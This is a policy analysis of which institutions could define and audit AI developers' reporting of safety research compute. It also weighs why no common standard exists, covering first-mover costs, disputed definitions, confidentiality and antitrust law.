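The tests conflict because many of the people with the technical skill work for developers, and bodies with legal authority usually have to consult widely before they change a rule. None of the candidates passes all five tests, and none appears to have offered to maintain a standard for safety effort. IFP has come closest to nominating one, by proposing that the US government's AI centre write guidelines on how companies should split their compute.

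### The OECD and the ISO committee

The OECD compares statistics and policies for the member governments that fund it. National experts maintain its Frascati Manual, so AI developers have no vote on the manual's definitions.

The OECD can also add to the manual between editions. In February 2025 it released a draft annex, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, for public comment until the end of March. The draft explains how to apply the five R&D criteria to software, including machine learning. It cites British tax guidance under which testing counts as R&D if the results feed back into development, but not if the tests only confirm that the software works. A company following that rule couldn't count a routine safety test of a finished model. The OECD has since published the guidance as a technical paper that complements the manual.

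In the same draft, the OECD writes that it isn't proposing concrete methods for measuring the role of AI in R&D, which is the closest any candidate comes to a refusal. The statement mostly concerns AI as a research tool, not research on AI safety, but it suggests the OECD's statisticians are not eager to take on a harder question.

The OECD has gone further in measuring AI investment. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), produced with two officials from the EU AI Office, estimates that the EU invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. It sorts the money into skills, R&D, data and equipment, and other intellectual property, with no category for safety. The estimates come from multiplying economy-wide statistics by coefficients drawn from patents, university courses and workforce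 data, without asking companies for information. This is reasonable for a country but can't show what share of its investment a single developer devotes to safety. Even for total AI investment, the paper expects that universally accepted frameworks "will take time to be finalised, endorsed and implemented".

The OECD could probably measure governments' safety funding sooner. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, OECD researchers used a list of key terms to find AI projects in 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. They call the method a prototype for measuring other research topics. A list of safety terms might help fill the gap in public funding figures, although it would miss projects that describe the work in other words.

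For company research, the OECD's main weakness is its limited access to data. Secrecy rules stop national statistics offices from passing on what individual companies report, which the OECD concedes makes misreporting hard to assess. The model survey questions in *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual* are also voluntary.

The other international candidate is SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, which pay for its work, though many of the experts they send work for technology companies. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. An annex asks organisations to document the people and computing resources behind their AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that they follow the standard. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. But the certificate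 doesn't show how much of those resources went to safety. The committee's main weakness is speed, since an ISO standard commonly takes about three years. Companies can also ignore a standard unless a law or a customer requires it.

### Government institutes

By October 2026 the US centre that IFP nominated had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has the technical skill that the OECD lacks, but its recent history is discouraging. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports an Associated Press investigation that found CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.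 In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

These events concern independence from politicians, but political pressure could have the same effect on a standard as pressure from developers. A White House that had promised not to slow AI companies down could discourage CAISSI from publishing a figure that embarrassed one of them.

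CAISSI is also short of money. The news aggregator Head Topics, in *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing a developer to a moderate level of assurance costs $1 million or more. If the budget figure is right, auditing five developers would take at least half of it.

Congress could strengthen the centre by putting it into law and authorising its funding. A House committee advanced a bill to do this in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the White House out of its work. The centre's authority would still be limited, because an executive order of 2 June lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to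 models. A bill introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but developers would send their information on training and safety tests to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that is unlikely to publish staffing figures.

The EU AI Office is stronger on access and authority. It is funded from the EU budget and can already demand information from model providers and fine them. Two of its officials have worked on the OECD's investment estimates. Its main weakness is that it belongs to the European Commission, which also wants Europe's AI industry to grow and has a poor record of counting progress towards its own climate target. It also has no power over developers that offer nothing in the EU.

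Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US cooperate through a network founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Each of the ten governments pays for its own institute, and Chinese developers are outside the network. In the founding statement, the members promised to help bring about "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance", which could easily have included common categories for research. They have since narrowed their focus. When they met in San Diego, they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

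The network completed its first best-practice document in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and log what they did. These are the skills needed to write definitions that different people can apply the same way. But the members plan to work next on testing AI agents, and the network has no power to compel companies.

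### Company-funded and accounting bodies

The Frontier Model Forum would have the least trouble getting the companies' cooperation, because they pay for it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to share safety practices and support research, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published a preliminary taxonomy of the safety tests that developers run before releasing a model, which shows that rivals can agree on common terms when the terms aren't used to rank them. A definition of safety effort would be more sensitive. If counting preference training moved a member from first place to fourth, that member would have a strong reason to oppose counting it, and the forum depends on its members' fees.

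The accounting standard-setters have solved the funding problem better. US law makes listed companies pay a fee that supports the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), so a company can't withhold its money because it dislikes a rule. The IFRS Foundation, which issued the climate standard IFRS S2, relies on contributions from many countries and firms. Regulators enforce both bodies' standards on listed companies. Of the other candidates, only the AI Office has as much authority, and its authority is over model providers. Neither the FASB nor the IFRS Foundation has staff who could tell safety research from capabilities research. In 2024, the foundation's sustainability board chose biodiversity and human capital as its next research topics.

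Compulsory accounts also leave room for evasion. According to the OECD, Amazon declined to identify R&D separately in its US financial reports, arguing that it researches, designs and maintains its products at the same time, so any dividing line would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with its approach to innovation. Anthropic's remark that safety isn't "siloed into one function" could support the same argument, and a regulator that had accepted it for R&D might accept it for safety.

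### Nonprofits and universities

The Future of Life Institute, which runs on donations, works quickly. It published the first edition of its index in November 2024 and the fourth in July 2026, and the graders finished the latest one within weeks of the 3 June cut-off for evidence. But the institute also campaigns on AI policy, and its advice to Anthropic includes restoring the company's promise to pause development. A company with a low safety share could dismiss the figure as part of a campaign. The institute cannot make companies answer its survey.

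Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, including some about compute. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, after the team revised the indicators. The index shows that a small team can update a standard quickly, but readers then can't tell how much of a change in scores is due to the companies. It has no legal authority, and the researchers need new grants and time for every edition.

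Epoch AI has the best record of estimating what companies don't disclose, such as how many chips they use. It is a nonprofit that depends on grants and commissioned work. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of hard mathematics problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only afterwards. Epoch has since acknowledged that it should have been more open. Its larger weakness as a maintainer of the standard is that it works from outside the companies, so it can't see what each computing job was for.

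The table shows how all the candidates rate on the five tests. The ratings are judgements based on these records, and another reader could reasonably rate several candidates one step higher or lower on some tests.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical skill | Access | Authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Strong | Partial: statistics, not AI safety | Weak | Weak over companies | Partial |
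| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak unless a law adopts its standard | Weak |
| CAISSI | Partial, given White House control | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| EU AI Office | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong within the EU | Partial |
| Network of institutes | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| FASB and IFRS Foundation | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong over listed companies | Weak |
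| Future of Life Institute | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Stanford's index team | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Epoch AI | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |

### Giving everything to one body

A single organization would write the definitions, collect the data and check it. The EU AI Office fits this role best. Its staff would see in the logs where a definition failed, such as when two companies reported the same kind of filter under different categories, and could correct the wording before the next report.

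If one government body maintained the standard, a single political decision could damage the whole system. CAISI's director was fired within days in April 2026, and the successor resigned a few months later, according to Head Topics. A body in that condition would produce neither definitions nor figures. Even a stable one would face a conflict of interest if it also enforced a minimum level of safety research, because it could make its own policy look successful by loosening the definition of what counts.

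Outside review can limit overstatement by a single keeper. The European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had overstated its climate spending, but it reported this in 2022, a year after the Commission had announced that it had met its target. A single keeper would therefore need a reviewer to check the figures before publication, which would amount to splitting the work.

### Splitting the work among three

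In US financial reporting, FASB writes the rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission collects the accounts, and private firms audit them. For safety effort, the OECD could write the definitions with technical help from the network of institutes, regulators such as the AI Office could collect the figures, and independent auditors could check them. Regulators would have to collect the figures because a statistics office couldn't show a company's answers to the auditors.

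Chan and colleagues propose a similar division of work for their measures of automation. Companies would track the figures, governments would set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry totals, and outside groups would estimate what they could from public sources.

Someone would also have to choose the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to developers, so that no company picked its own. The proposal covers safety evaluations, but an accredited auditor could also sample job logs. In the paper, Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so they want the government to oversee private auditors instead of testing models itself.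 However, the fees would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out.

Splitting the work could leave nobody responsible for deciding hard cases. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer has counted $300 million of preference training as pure safety research. The developer says the definition allows it, the AI Office asks the OECD what the definition means, and the OECD's experts need the agreement of several dozen governments. The next annual report could be due before those governments agree.

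Accountants have set up small panels to settle urgent questions that arise between revisions of a standard. A panel for safety effort could have 30 days to rule on each question, and its ruling would stand until the OECD changed the definition. That would make the arrangement workable, though still slower and more expensive than a single body.

### Starting with a nonprofit's draft

A nonprofit could instead write the standard, try it with a few willing companies and later hand it to a public body, as happened with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and IFRS S2. A university team could probably draft a dozen categories, a rule for dual-use work and a reporting form within a year. ISO and IEC have a fast route for specifications written by others. SPDX, a format for listing software components, came from a project of the nonprofit Linux Foundation and became an international standard that way in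 2021. US state laws might give a draft some weight as an industry best practice before a public body adopts it.

Critics of this route can fairly object that voluntary reporting attracts companies that expect to look good. Those companies would also help test the draft, so its definitions might end up favoring them. Enforcement could come too late, since the Greenhouse Gas Protocol went 22 years without it and frontier AI may change beyond recognition in a fraction of that time.

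The early volunteers would be useful even if they were unrepresentative. Having two companies classify the same 50 project descriptions would show which definitions people read differently, and would require no legal power. A public body such as the AI Office could shorten the wait by announcing at the start that it would put the nonprofit's form into an information request after a one-year trial. Companies would then have a reason to join the trial, since they would have to fill in the form anyway and could still influence its questions.

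## Why no common standard exists yet

Frontier developers already answer questionnaires, publish safety frameworks and let evaluators into their offices, yet no two of them count safety effort in the same way. The main reason is probably that nobody requires them to publish a figure, and a company that publishes one alone can look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. The next most important reasons are disagreement about what counts as safety, then weak demand from investors. Confidentiality explains why some figures are missing, but not why the most useful one is. Antitrust law explains very little about the lack of reporting, but a lot about why rivals haven't agreed on a minimum level of safety effort. This ranking is a judgement based on how well each explanation predicts what companies have done.

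### The cost of reporting first

Suppose company A uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety and company B uses 3 percent. Neither has published a figure, and the public assumes that any company that talks a lot about safety uses about 10 percent. The table shows what the public would then believe.

| | B stays silent | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 10%, B 10% | A 10%, B 3% |
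| **A publishes** | A 6%, B 10% | A 6%, B 3% |

Lab A may do twice as much safety research as lab B, but each looks better if it doesn't report its effort, whatever the other does. If A reports first, it seems to do less than B. A rule requiring both to report would show that A does more, so A might support it, but B would have strong reason to oppose it.

Something similar has already happened. Anthropic's 6 percent looks poor beside OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, although the two can't be compared directly.

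Economists have a standard objection to this argument, which is that if the public assumed the worst about silent companies, A would publish to show that it wasn't the worst, and B would soon have to follow. But silence looks suspicious only when other companies are reporting, and outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad figure or has never calculated one.

The disadvantage of going first can't be the whole explanation. Three companies said Glass.ai's count was too low. By the reasoning in the table, they should have gained by publishing their own numbers, but none did. Perhaps their numbers were higher only under definitions that outsiders wouldn't accept.

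AI companies have also become less open in general. Stanford's index fell from 58 to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though changes in method may account for part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team made several indicators stricter and scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. The new companies can't explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, but the stricter indicators might explain some of those drops. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

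Legal duties seem to change what companies disclose. Anthropic's prospectus gave its total spending on compute but no figure for safety, which no rule required. Pending US bills wouldn't require one either. Tam's *United States*, an entry on a law firm's blog, lists federal proposals for independent audits, incident reports and tests before release, but no duty to report resources. None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026.

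### Disagreement over what safety covers

A duty to report would not alone produce comparable figures, because companies would still draw the boundary of safety research in different places. The lack of a definition also increases the disadvantage of reporting first. Suppose company A publishes a safety figure of 6 percent and, like Anthropic, counts ties between safety and capability as capability. Company B's figure under that rule is 3 percent, but B could honestly report 9 percent by counting all its dual-use work. If B publishes second, it can choose the higher figure and look better than A.

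Some companies may benefit from the lack of a common standard. *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026), an opinion column in El Financiero, compares AI safety with corporate climate goals, where incompatible metrics let companies make hard-to-verify promises while changing little in practice. The columnist expects similar "safety-washing" in AI.

This disagreement is a good explanation for why the figures don't match, but a weaker one for why there are so few, and it can't explain why a company would publish nothing. OpenAI could say how many people work on its alignment team without settling what safety is. Anthropic published a share under its own rule, and Stanford's team scored 13 companies without waiting for them to agree on what openness means. Chan and colleagues warn that comparing companies without standard ways of measuring could mislead, but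 they still recommend that companies start tracking their figures now. People also tend to settle definitions once somebody needs the number, as governments did for R&D in 1963.

### Little demand from investors

An investor campaign spread emissions reporting, but no similar campaign appears to exist for safety figures. Investors also have mixed reasons to want these figures, because they could see the same share of spending on safety as protection against a costly accident or as money that will earn nothing.

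Evidence of investor interest is thin because most frontier developers are either private or part of much larger companies. A private company's backers can ask for figures confidentially, so the lack of a public number doesn't prove they aren't interested. Shareholders in Google or Meta would see any safety research as a tiny part of a business that mostly sells advertising. Anthropic's listing will be a better test. If analysts never ask on earnings calls what share of its research goes to safety, its rivals will have little reason to prepare that figure for their own listings.

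### Confidentiality

Companies have real secrets to protect. Chan and colleagues rate the commercial sensitivity of each metric they propose, and note that in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The EU's AI Act has since required some disclosure. The Stanford team found companies most secretive about training data and training compute, information rivals could use, but also about how people use their models and what effects the models have.

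The ratings cover AI research as a whole. The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to the safety share, which Chan and colleagues don't rate.

| Figure | Sensitivity | What a rival could learn | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by activity | High | How much compute the company has and how productively it uses it | Delay, ranges, or percentages without amounts |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Moderate | The basic structure of the budget, but no techniques | Annual figures |
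| Researchers by team | Moderate to high | Research strategy, if performance goals are included | Leaving out pay and goals, and merging small teams |
| Safety share of research compute | Not rated | Very little, if the company publishes no amounts | Publishing the percentage alone |

Headcount is less secret than its rating suggests. Chan and colleagues are mostly concerned about salaries and performance goals, and they point out that outsiders can already gather some staff numbers from LinkedIn, as Glass.ai did.

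Reporting the safety share also takes some care. If the invented company published both its 3 percent share and the $240 million behind it, a rival could calculate that it spends $8 billion on research compute. Publishing only the percentage would reveal neither amount.

Delaying publication works well for hiding current amounts from rivals. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, a total published six months late is half the current one, and a rival would have to guess the growth rate to estimate the current total. The delay is a bigger problem for readers in a crisis, when they want to know whether a company has just cut its safety teams.

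Ranges work better for total research compute than for the share that goes to safety. A company could report $5 billion to $10 billion of research compute and reveal little beyond what outside estimates already suggest. But if it reported a safety share of 5 to 10 percent, readers couldn't see a cut from 9 to 6 percent, which is the kind of change they most want to see. Industry totals would best protect each company's information, but staff and investors couldn't use them to compare companies.

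Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to withhold a detailed, current breakdown of compute, but not a single percentage. Anthropic has published such a percentage without revealing how much compute its research used that week.

### What antitrust law restricts

The argument that antitrust law stops companies from reporting their safety effort comes from a wider debate about whether rivals may cooperate on safety at all. The International Center for Law & Economics, for example, quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". No company appears to have made this argument about its own reporting.

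Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, forbids rivals from agreeing on matters that each should decide alone, such as prices or how much to produce. In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

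Sharing information can also break the law if it helps rivals act together. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels. Guests alleged that the hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, and that each hotel gave the software current, non-public data on prices and occupancy. In 2025, another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes that such cases depend on whether the software pools rivals' non-public information.

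EU law goes further because Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown reports that European enforcers think evidence of information exchange can be enough. But the European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat public, old or combined data as much less of a concern than fresh figures that rivals share privately.

These rules affect three acts very differently.

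A common definition carries little antitrust risk, because the companies would agree only on how to count, and each would still decide how much to spend. They wouldn't need to meet, because a university or the OECD could write the definition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about safety cooperation. One replied that a standard-setting organisation might work under current law, and another said that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. A definition could also do this, for example by counting only safety work that large companies can afford. Smaller developers should therefore have a say in it.

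A company takes little legal risk by publishing a figure for its own past safety effort, but a promise that depends on rivals is less safe. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September 2026 paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, relying largely on their leaders' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. Announcing "we will give safety 20 percent if the others do" would be closer to the conduct they complain about than publishing last quarter's figure.

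**Agreeing on a minimum share** carries legal risk. If five developers agreed to each use a quarter of their compute for safety, they would limit how much each could use to improve its products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that authorities or plaintiffs could portray agreements to slow down as restricting output or innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover them. Safety is not a reliable defence either. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. One of the Chamber's experts thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

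A minimum set by law would avoid this problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. They could also lobby for such a law together.

### What officials have said and proposed

The US government created some of the uncertainty. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, calling the methods outdated, as American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* explains. They had also withdrawn older "safety zones" for sharing information. Those zones generally protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any figure. An industry total for safety compute could have met these conditions, though one very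 large developer might have exceeded the 25 percent limit. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance, including on data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the best case that this uncertainty matters. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had not discussed how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. The article supports a bipartisan bill, introduced in July 2026, that its contributors advised on. The bill would protect companies that share information about six kinds of severe risk or jointly delay a model because of them. The companies would have to prove good faith and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. It is unclear whether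 a joint promise to spend a minimum share on safety would qualify, because such a promise is not itself a delay.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the Chamber's panel also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance.

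Guidance would help less than companies might hope, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a specific plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow when companies need to act on a new threat. That delay would hardly matter for a reporting form that companies would use for years.

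### Telling a reason from an excuse

A company can sincerely believe any of these explanations, and its behaviour can still show that the explanation isn't what is stopping it.

| Explanation | How much it explains | What would suggest an excuse | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report, so going first is costly | Most | Opposing a rule that would make every company report at once | OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for national rules on risk, but not on reporting resources |
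| No agreed definition | A lot, mainly why figures don't match | Rejecting an outside count without offering another | All three companies that disputed Glass.ai's count declined to correct it |
| Little investor demand | Some, on thin evidence | Giving investors a safety figure in private while withholding it from the public | None known |
| Confidentiality | Why amounts are missing, but not percentages | Publishing more revealing figures, or refusing even a delayed range | Anthropic's prospectus gives its total compute spending |
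| Antitrust | Why there is no joint minimum | Never asking the Justice Department about a shared reporting form | No public request is known |

Companies report comparable figures when it suits them. They run the same public coding and mathematics tests as their rivals and compare the scores in launch announcements. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results to keep sharing them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may be left out. Companies also classify their R&D spending under standard tax definitions despite many borderline cases, which suggests that disputed boundaries don't prevent them from reporting when money depends on it.

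The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a test score doesn't reveal a company's budget and somebody else has already written the test. A university team could run a fairer trial by sending every developer the same one-page form, with a fixed definition of safety research and a fixed rule for dual-use work. The form would ask only what share of last year's research compute went to safety. Companies could answer with a range, and the team could publish all the answers on the same day so that nobody went first. A developer that still refused could not easily blame confidentiality, antitrust law or the lack of a definition.
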